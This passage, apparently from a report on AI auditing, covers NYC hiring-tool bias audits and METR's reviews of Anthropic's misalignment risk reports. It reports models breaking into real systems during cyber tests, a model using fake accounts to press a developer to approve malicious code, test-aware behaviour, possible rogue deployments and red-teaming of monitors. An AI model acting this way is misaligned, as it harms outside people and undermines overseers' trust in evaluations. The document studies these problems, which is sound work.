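On 27 November, the House of Commons committee that covers business and science asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive. "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," White added. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

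Byrne's distinction is sound. If competitors are the concern, Anthropic could let a few committee members or their advisers read the report in a secure room, as Illinois will let developers do with their auditors. The report could leak, and a parliamentary committee may lack the expertise to judge the evidence. A government body such as the AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, might be a better reader for the most technical parts.

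Under Transluce's agreement, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redaction to the committee. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is still part of the OpenAI organisation, so it does not replace an outside reader of the findings.

The evaluator can also judge the redactions. When Anthropic published a risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including scope. This works best when the developer wrote the report, because an evaluator is a less neutral judge of redactions in its own.

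Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a field cannot develop safety standards if its auditors' judgement is opaque. AI auditing depends heavily on judgement because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and developers do not make standardised claims that an auditor can simply confirm or reject. A financial auditor can keep a client's records private because other accountants know roughly what the auditor did with them. AI evaluators have no such shared practice yet, so each redaction does more harm.

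In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But the contract should set a date after which the evaluator may publish even if the problem isn't fixed, or a slow repair could postpone a bad report indefinitely.

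### What employees may tell an auditor

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

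The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been a point of contact for one of the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face break-in. He says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was his job. According to Koch, Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang's case seems different. She says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an OpenAI error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their job mandates.

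Koch writes that OpenAI repeated its accusation without giving further evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either account could deter an employee from speaking to an evaluator. If OpenAI is right, staff can lose their jobs for crossing a line that three experienced researchers say they did not see, and the risk is even greater if the researchers are right.

An audit contract should therefore settle what employees may tell the auditor. It could give every employee written permission to discuss anything within the audit's scope, and put the duty of confidentiality on the auditor. Particularly dangerous material, such as a model's weights or customers' data, could go through a secure channel. If the company wanted to discipline someone over contact with the auditor, an independent board committee could review the case first, and the auditor could learn of it before finishing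 the report. These terms would not protect an employee who used the audit as cover for passing secrets to a competitor.

OpenAI's present terms are much narrower. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That is defensible because employees can be wrong and because Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule for employees outside the approved list is harder to defend. NPR reports that if one of them approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem could not explain it to Apollo without the company knowing first.

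## Auditing a hiring system for bias, with a worked example

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of some hiring tools. The auditor needs a list of applicants, the sex and ethnicity of each, and a record of what the tool decided. The rest of the audit is mostly division, using a formula the city has published.

### Who must do what

The New York City Council passed *Int. No. 1894-A* in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law forbids employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer is responsible for meeting this requirement, even if a vendor built the tool and holds most of the data. A vendor may arrange one audit for all its customers, but each customer must still make sure the audit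 has been done.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars anyone who helped to build, distribute or use a tool from auditing it. During the audit, the auditor also cannot have an employment relationship with the employer or the vendor, or a material financial interest in either. The department does not approve auditors, according to its guidance *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), so nobody checks these conditions in advance.

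If the tool decides who moves forward, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool selected. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. If the tool only gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants.

The auditor does this for the two sexes, for seven federal categories of race and ethnicity, and for the 14 combinations of the two, which makes 23 ratios. The data must come from real use of the tool, and may combine several employers' records. An employer can rely on these combined records only if it contributed its own or has never used the tool before. The auditor may use invented or specially collected "test data" when there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, but the department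 has not defined "statistically significant".

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit in the jobs section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group with their rates and ratios, and the number of applicants whose sex or ethnicity is unknown. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

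### Working out the ratio

Suppose 700 people apply for a job and a tool decides whom to interview.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 120 ÷ 400 = 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 66 | 66 ÷ 300 = 22% | 0.22 ÷ 0.30 = 0.73 |

A woman who applied was 73% as likely as a man to get an interview. If the tool had selected women at the same rate as men, it would have selected 90 women instead of 66.

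People usually judge this number by the four-fifths guideline. California used a version of it in the early 1970s, and federal agencies adopted it in their 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "as evidence of adverse impact" (quoted in Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). Four-fifths of 30% is 24%, or 72 of the 300 women, so this tool falls six women short.

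The guideline is a rule of thumb for deciding which cases deserve a closer look. An employer with a ratio of 0.73 may be able to justify its procedure, and one with 0.85 can lose a discrimination case. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, but the order did not repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.73, or 0.30, and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The four-fifths guideline still matters in practice. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people working with the law, and nine cited four-fifths as a flawed target that they had to address for their clients.

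The ratio also doesn't show how easily chance could have produced it. Chance is a poor explanation here, because if the tool treated men and women alike, a gap of eight percentage points or more would appear in only about two of every 100 groups of this size. The city doesn't require auditors to calculate this, but anyone can do it from the published counts.

### Why small groups mislead

Suppose 12 of the 700 applicants belong to one ethnic group and the tool selects two of them, a selection rate of 16.7%. If the most selected ethnic group has a rate of 30%, the impact ratio is 0.56, which looks much worse than the women's 0.73. But if the tool had selected one more of the 12, the rate would be 25% and the ratio 0.83, above the four-fifths threshold.

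With so few people, both results could easily happen by luck. A tool that gives each member of this group a 30% chance of selection, the same as the best-treated group, will still select two or fewer of the 12 about a quarter of the time. A tool that gives them only a 15% chance will select three or more about as often, and its audit will then show a reassuring impact ratio of 0.83 or better.

The city's rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In this example, 2% of 700 is 14 people, so the auditor could leave out the ratio for the group of 12. The summary must still give the reason for the omission, the number of applicants in the group and their selection rate, so a reader could calculate the missing ratio by dividing 16.7% by 30%.

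A percentage is an odd way to decide whether a group is too small to analyze, because the reliability of a rate depends mainly on the number of people. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, though that is more than enough people for a good estimate. In a small pool, the auditor must include groups that are far too small for one. One of the department's own examples has 168 applicants, including four men and four women who are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander. Three of the men and two of the women score above the median, so a difference of one person gives the men a ratio of 1.00 and the women 0.67.

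Audits often leave out the same groups. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 audit reports and found that they omitted 20% of the impact ratios under the 2% rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups. It would be better to combine several years of records until a group is large enough for a reliable ratio, and to publish a margin of error in the meantime. The federal guidelines already discount gaps that rest on small numbers and allow evidence from a longer period.

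### What the calculation leaves out

**Job performance.** A tool that chose interviewees by lottery would be useless, but its ratios would be close to 1.00 for every large group. In published audits, Gerchick and colleagues found auditors who had filled their test data with random scores, and one set of test data with the same selection rate for every group. A ratio of 0.73 could come from a fair test of a skill that the job needs, or from software that marks people down for a gap in their CV. Under the federal guidelines, a low ratio leads to a check of whether the procedure is related to the job, but the city's audit doesn't include that check.

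The law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, not age or disability. If an employer is worried about an age discrimination claim like the one against Workday, the required ratios would not help it assess that risk. It could ask the auditor to add age groups, since the city's requirements are a minimum.

The department's guidance exempts tools that search a database of CVs or invite people to apply, so an audit can miss bias against people who never applied. If such a tool invites 2,000 men and 200 women, and a second tool then selects male and female applicants at the same rate, the audit of the second tool will show a ratio of 1.00.

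**How staff use the scores.** Suppose that half of 400 men and half of 400 women score above the median, so the ratio between the two groups' rates is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 40 people with the highest scores, and 30 of them are men, a woman's chance of an interview is a third of a man's. Selection rates have a different weakness. The city's example counts the people an employer selected for interview "after use of" the tool, so the rate may reflect decisions by staff as well as by software. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules largely let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

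Missing information can matter as much as any of these. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of published audits lacked the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. They calculated how far the ratios could move by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. Suppose 100 more people in the example applied without stating their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 66 out of 400 and the ratio 0.55. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 166 out of 400 and the ratio 1.38.

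Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that those are extremes. By this method, 70% of the ratios they could check might actually have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors are not allowed to guess people's sex or ethnicity to fill these gaps, but some told Groves and colleagues that this still happens, often based on applicants' names. One client had no data on gender and assumed a 50/50 split.

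### What employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits as a job seeker might. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, they searched for up to 30 minutes per employer, checking the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report.

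The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for example, warehouses or restaurants. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants. When the researchers wrote to the employers, two of the 26 that replied supplied an audit that the students had missed, and an ordinary job seeker would presumably do no better at finding these reports.

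The study cannot show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%, the law covers its use of the tool. A second employer that gives the same tool's score and the interview 40% each needs no audit, as long as the score never overrules anything else.

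Outsiders cannot see these weights, and in most companies nobody writes them down so neatly. The employer decides whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. They may have been right. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell a silent employer that is obeying the law from one that is breaking it. They give seven possible reasons for the silence, which have quite different legal consequences:

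| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It has decided that its tool is not covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but keeps it private | Yes, if its tool is covered |
| It sends notices to candidates by email or post | Not by doing that, but a covered tool also needs a public audit summary |
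| It has posted the documents where few people will find them | Probably, since the summary must be clear and conspicuous |

An employer could reasonably risk keeping a bad audit private. If the city noticed, a year of daily fines at the highest rate would total $547,500, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants bring a much larger lawsuit. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. They also know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8.

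This would help explain why the published results looked so good. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the study were below 0.8. (The paper also gives a figure of 96% above 0.8, which doesn't quite match, but few ratios were low by either count.) Auditors, by contrast, said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths test.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits, published by 31 organisations between July 2023 and November 2024, and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This result is closer to the earlier study's than it looks, because a single audit can contain 23 ratios. If each ratio had an independent 3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of audits of that size would contain at least one. A single low ratio, particularly for a small group, is therefore weak evidence against a tool.

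The reports in the larger collection are also hard to use. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which jobs the tool had screened people for. Several employers using HireVue's software posted matching results, probably because the auditor had pooled their data, and readers often could not tell how much of the data came from each employer. Only 13 of 25 reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although an employer still using a covered tool needs a new audit every year.

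### What auditors saw from the inside

Groves and colleagues sent 42 invitations and held 17 interviews between July 2023 and January 2024. The interviews may not represent the auditing industry as a whole, because some firms with published audits declined and the big management consultancies were not yet doing this work. They are still the best evidence of what happens before a report appears.

Getting the data was harder than doing the calculation, because the law places duties on the employer while the vendor often holds the records. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor". The same person said that a bad-faith auditor could easily pick the rows of data that would give "stellar results", since the guidance barely covers how to choose them. The summary must disclose where the data came from and should explain any limits, but a reader cannot check whether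 the choice of data made the tool look better than it is.

The auditors also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some only helped clients prepare, some did the calculation, some also advised on how to fix problems, and some certified other people's audits. A few early audits were done by another department of the same employer, on the theory that a separate department was independent. The rules forbid this because an auditor cannot have an employment relationship with the employer during the audit.

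Several auditors nevertheless saw some good in the law. One said it had got clients to think about responsible AI and document their systems. Another called it "the first pancake", meaning a first attempt that was bound to be flawed but had to be made. *Null Compliance* describes a more direct effect on one employer, which had stopped using such tools for its New York jobs. Nobody knows whether the people now reading the applications are any fairer.

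### The Comptroller's review and 2026

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department relied mainly on complaints but received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information line, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI, sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

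The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. None of these has been proved, but the large difference suggests that the department was not reading the audits closely. It had made little use of the city's own technology experts.

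All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the check covered only employers that had at least tried to comply.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Its point about the lack of evidence is weak, because a system that loses most complaints and doesn't search for violations would turn up little evidence even if violations were widespread.

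The department has had a new commissioner since early 2026, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November he had more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and it advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. The council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

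More staff would make it easier to check published audits, but the department also needs a way to find the missing ones. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer uses the result, and putting every audit in one public collection. A smaller change would require each large employer to file a short statement that it uses no such tool, has an audit, or considers its tool exempt, with the reason. Some employers would answer falsely, but the department could then investigate a specific claim instead of guessing why an employer had published no audit.

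## Reviewing a frontier developer's safety claims

A developer that rates the risk from its models as low is making a prediction. An outside reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports it, because nobody can count disasters that have not happened the way an auditor can count the applicants a hiring tool rejected. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of one such prediction by Anthropic.

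### Anthropic's argument

In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. One chapter concerns misalignment, when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low" for the models it had on 15 July. Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

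The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims:

| Anthropic's claim, in plainer words | What could make it wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. The models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly | A skill that the tests failed to bring out |
| 2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about will do little harm | A familiar fault in a more dangerous setting |
| 3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally, and that nobody has found, is very unlikely | A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test |
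| 4. Undiscovered misalignment that appears only in some contexts will do little harm | A rare trigger in an important job |
| 5. Safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe from the problems in claims 2 and 4 | Gaps in monitoring |
| 6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the problem in claim 3 | A model that knows how to avoid the safeguards |
| 7. Anthropic has considered the important routes to harm | A route that it left out |
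| 8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds in misalignment is low | An insider or intruder who tampers with training |

Anthropic admits to some of these weaknesses. Its stated limitations include the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they grow.

Much depends on claim 3, because Anthropic has only modest confidence in its safeguards if that claim is wrong. Its four arguments for the claim draw on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of how they behave. Anthropic thinks each argument alone makes hidden, general misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely".

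Adding up arguments in this way works best if they don't share a weakness. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and runs two checks. Each check always clears a well-behaved model, but it also clears a misaligned one a third of the time. The reviewer's estimate should fall to about 8% after one clean check, and to about 3% after two if the checks are independent. But if a misaligned model that passes the first check would always pass the second, the estimate should stay at about 8%.

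### What METR accepted and what it did not

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as "relatively lightweight". They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, because METR had agreed to the review before negotiating employee-like access to the company. Such a review does not meet even the lowest AI Assurance Level, which calls for outside tests and interviews.

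Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made minor edits after feedback from Anthropic but changed none of its conclusions before publication.

Reviewers who have only a written argument can still check whether each conclusion follows from the evidence, whether the same evidence would have appeared if the conclusion were false, and whether the argument leaves anything out. But they have to take the developer's word for what its experiments found.

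Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

So METR accepted the conclusion without accepting much of the proof, which is coherent. A company can safely leave a trainee alone in the office without knowing whether the trainee is honest, as long as the trainee can't access its bank account. It needs to know a good deal more before it grants that access.

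An agreement that rests on a model's limited capabilities can quickly go out of date. METR published its review three months after the date to which Anthropic's rating applied. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. If a reviewer can no longer tell what a model is unable to do, the strongest reason for METR's October verdict disappears, even if the model's behaviour has not got worse.

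METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring, the systems that search the records of AI agents at work for signs of misbehaviour, was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Jurkovic and colleagues came to this view because of examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. This is a good argument for letting a reviewer see the private version even when there is no time for anything else.

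Safeguards can also fail for a long time without the developer noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes one such failure, an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse. The gap is covered in a different chapter from the one METR reviewed in October, but it is a reason for caution about any argument that depends on safeguards working as designed.

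### Five reviews in thirteen months

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's arguments for a year by then. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first of these reports, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for obligations the company might later take on. The report put the risk of catastrophe from models acting against their developer at very low, but not fully negligible. METR (2025) reviewed that conclusion and Anthropic's claim that it would also hold for some future models, with more access than METR would have a year later. Sam Bowman of Anthropic said in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that METR and Anthropic's internal reviewers had each disagreed with parts of the report but agreed with its conclusion.

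In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. This time it also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but it considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about Anthropic's tests for misalignment. The model might have recognised some of them as tests, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that they had missed, so it suspected that they had missed other misbehaviour too.

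METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This was reasonable evidence, but it could reflect only incidents that someone had noticed. In January, an early version of the same model had broken into an outside party's computer system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic did not discover this until August, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR's statement was still accurate because the break-in did not happen in public use, but the delay shows how long an incident can go unnoticed in a company's own records.

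METR also began attacking safeguards instead of just reading about them. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. A vulnerability found this way is much better evidence than a reviewer's doubts about a written description, although failing to find one in three weeks would prove little.

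In May, METR declined to endorse Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. It criticised Anthropic's use of survey evidence and identified a route to harm that Anthropic had left out.

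The same month, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment that started from METR's own question rather than a developer's argument. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning that they would keep running without human knowledge. It studied the abilities and alignment of the companies' most capable internal models, and the monitoring around them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal deployment of this kind.

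METR's finding is more worrying than "very low risk", but both can be true. An agent could run unnoticed for a while without causing a catastrophe, and a small rogue deployment might be easy to shut down. The findings differ largely because Anthropic's reports estimate how likely the worst outcome is, while METR asked whether an early step towards it was possible. METR's question is more useful to a reader who wants early warning. Assessing four companies at once also made it harder for any one of them to set the terms of its assessment.

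METR has since combined the two approaches. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data from a parallel investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The October review therefore had less access, but it was no less frank.

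### Why a clean test result says little about rare failures

METR's preference for evidence about capabilities has a mathematical basis. Testers can often learn what a model can do from a moderate number of attempts, but they may need millions to learn how rarely it does something terrible.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1 in 1,000, but cannot rule out a rate just below that. If people use the model a million times a day, such a rate would produce almost 1,000 failures a day.

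If a system passes every test, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 divided by the number of tests, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. To bring that limit down to one failure in a million uses, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. Even then, a system used a million times a day could fail once a day.

The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 500, or 2,000 failures a day, even after 3,000 clean results. METR's doubts about the sensitivity of Anthropic's tests therefore matter a great deal.

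The tests cannot show whether the model fails 1,000 times a day or never. That difference is crucial if a single failure could be catastrophic. Evidence that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe avoids this problem, because it then matters much less how often the model might try.

In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. If each incident took up one transcript, that is about 1 in 47,000. Someone who read 3,000 of the transcripts at random would have had only about a 6% chance of finding one of the incidents.

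The scan also missed some transcripts, including those of the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. This result is far more reassuring than 3,000 clean tests, but it depends on the first pass selecting the right transcripts and on Claude detecting misbehaviour by Claude models.

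### Test cases are not a random sample

The rule of three applies to tests drawn at random from the situations in which people will use the model. Testers almost never have such a sample. They write tests for dangers they have already thought of, often with several slightly different versions of the same test. If a model passes one version, it will probably pass the others for the same reason, so 3,000 tests may provide far fewer than 3,000 independent pieces of evidence.

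Failures also come in clusters. All four incidents that Anthropic found happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A million correctly configured tests might have revealed nothing about how the models would behave in that situation.

The UK's AI Security Institute found a much higher rate in one demanding setting. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to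 Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

The institute's rate of nine in 43, or about 21%, does not show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. A clean sample of ordinary use would not be very reassuring either. Suppose that one use in 100,000 resembles the institute's test. A random sample of 3,000 uses would have only a 3% chance of including such a case. But a million uses a day would include about ten, and at the institute's rate the model would misbehave in about two of them.

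Models can also behave differently when they detect a test or an evaluator, as Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in the August 2026 Transluce study. Running more tests does not correct for this, because the model may recognise each additional test as easily as the first.

A reviewer can get a more representative sample by examining records of real use, if privacy rules and the developer allow it. That sample will still reflect past users and an earlier version of the model. It is better to use both random records, to estimate how often ordinary failures occur, and deliberately difficult tests, to look for rare situations that a random sample would miss. The reviewer should not combine the results into a single failure rate.

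### What judgement adds to a compliance check

A compliance auditor with yes-or-no criteria could examine Anthropic's *Risk Report* in a few days. The auditor would check whether the company published it on time, whether it covers every model that the policy requires, whether it describes the monitoring, and whether the right people approved it. Two competent auditors with the same documents would probably give the same answers. But the report could meet every criterion while the evidence remained, in METR's words, far from adequate.

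Expert reviewers can catch faults that nobody has written a criterion for. METR's reviewers noticed the missing route to harm in May because they had thought about how automated research could go wrong. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* makes a similar criticism of several developers. It concerns the possible spread of misalignment between AI agents during use, even if the model was well behaved after training. Some developers had not discussed this at all. Anthropic had discussed it in an earlier risk report, and Redwood's reviewer largely agreed with the analysis, but the overall risk assessment later in that report did not refer to it. The report would still have met a checklist item such as "discusses the spread of misalignment".

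The reviewers' expertise also limits what they find. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. Three specialists in misalignment may miss a computer security flaw that a security auditor would find quickly.

Expert judgement is also harder to repeat. Two careful reviewers can accept the same facts and still disagree because they have different expectations about how AI models behave or different ideas of what "low" risk means. One may take it to mean a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other a 0.01% chance. Asking both for a number would at least reveal that disagreement, even if neither number is very reliable.

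Other disagreements concern the explanation for a result. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute both found that Mythos 5 behaved more aggressively than any other model they tested. But XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If training is the cause, people can expect better behaviour in real use, but if the cause is test awareness, the newer models might be no safer than Mythos 5. The test scores are the same in either case, so settling the question would require a new experiment.

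Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks this makes outside review closer to science than to verification. Cotra wants investigators to form their own hypotheses and look for evidence that would distinguish between them. That seems right for judging whether a model is misaligned. Checking whether the company kept its logs or trained its staff would waste scarce experts, since a compliance auditor can do it more cheaply and with less room for argument. The compliance audit should come first, though, because the expert reviewers will need those logs.

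## Reporting the findings and following them up

The headline "METR agrees with Anthropic" would have been accurate about METR's October review but would have misled almost everyone who read no further. A good audit report makes such misreadings difficult and gives the auditee specific problems to fix.

### What the report should contain

The yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 of the act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, sets out what the audit report must contain at a minimum. The auditor must declare its interests, describe what it examined and how, list the outsiders it consulted, and give an opinion. If that opinion is not fully positive, the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timeframe for completing them.

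The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) also requires the auditor to justify the size of each sample, disclose any change of method during the audit, and attach its contract with the platform. The auditor must state its "materiality threshold", meaning how large an error has to be before it affects the conclusion.

Here is how an invented report on a hiring tool might look:

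| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope and exclusions | Version 4 of the ranking software, as one employer used it from January to June 2027; excludes video interviews |
| Criteria | (1) The vendor records every decision. (2) Women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. (3) A person reviews a rejection within ten days if the applicant asks; up to 2% may be late. (4) The vendor did not train the software on photographs |
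| Methods | Recalculation of all 8,200 decisions; a random sample of 200 review requests; nine interviews |
| Access refused | The vendor would not show its training data |
| Findings by severity | Serious: 46 of the 200 requests got no review within ten days. Moderate: one employee can delete records without anyone noticing |
| Conclusions | (1) Met with reservations. (2) Met. (3) Not met. (4) Unable to conclude |
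| Auditee's reply | The employer will add two reviewers by 30 September; the vendor maintains that its training data is a trade secret |
| Expiry | 30 June 2028, or earlier if the vendor replaces the model or the employer changes its cut-off score |

Severity should depend on how much harm a fault can do, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo the harm. If findings aren't ranked by severity, a vendor can fix nine trivial faults, leave a serious one, and announce that it has dealt with 90% of the findings.

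The auditee's reply belongs in the same document as the finding, but under the auditee's name, so that readers don't mistake a promise for something the auditor has checked.

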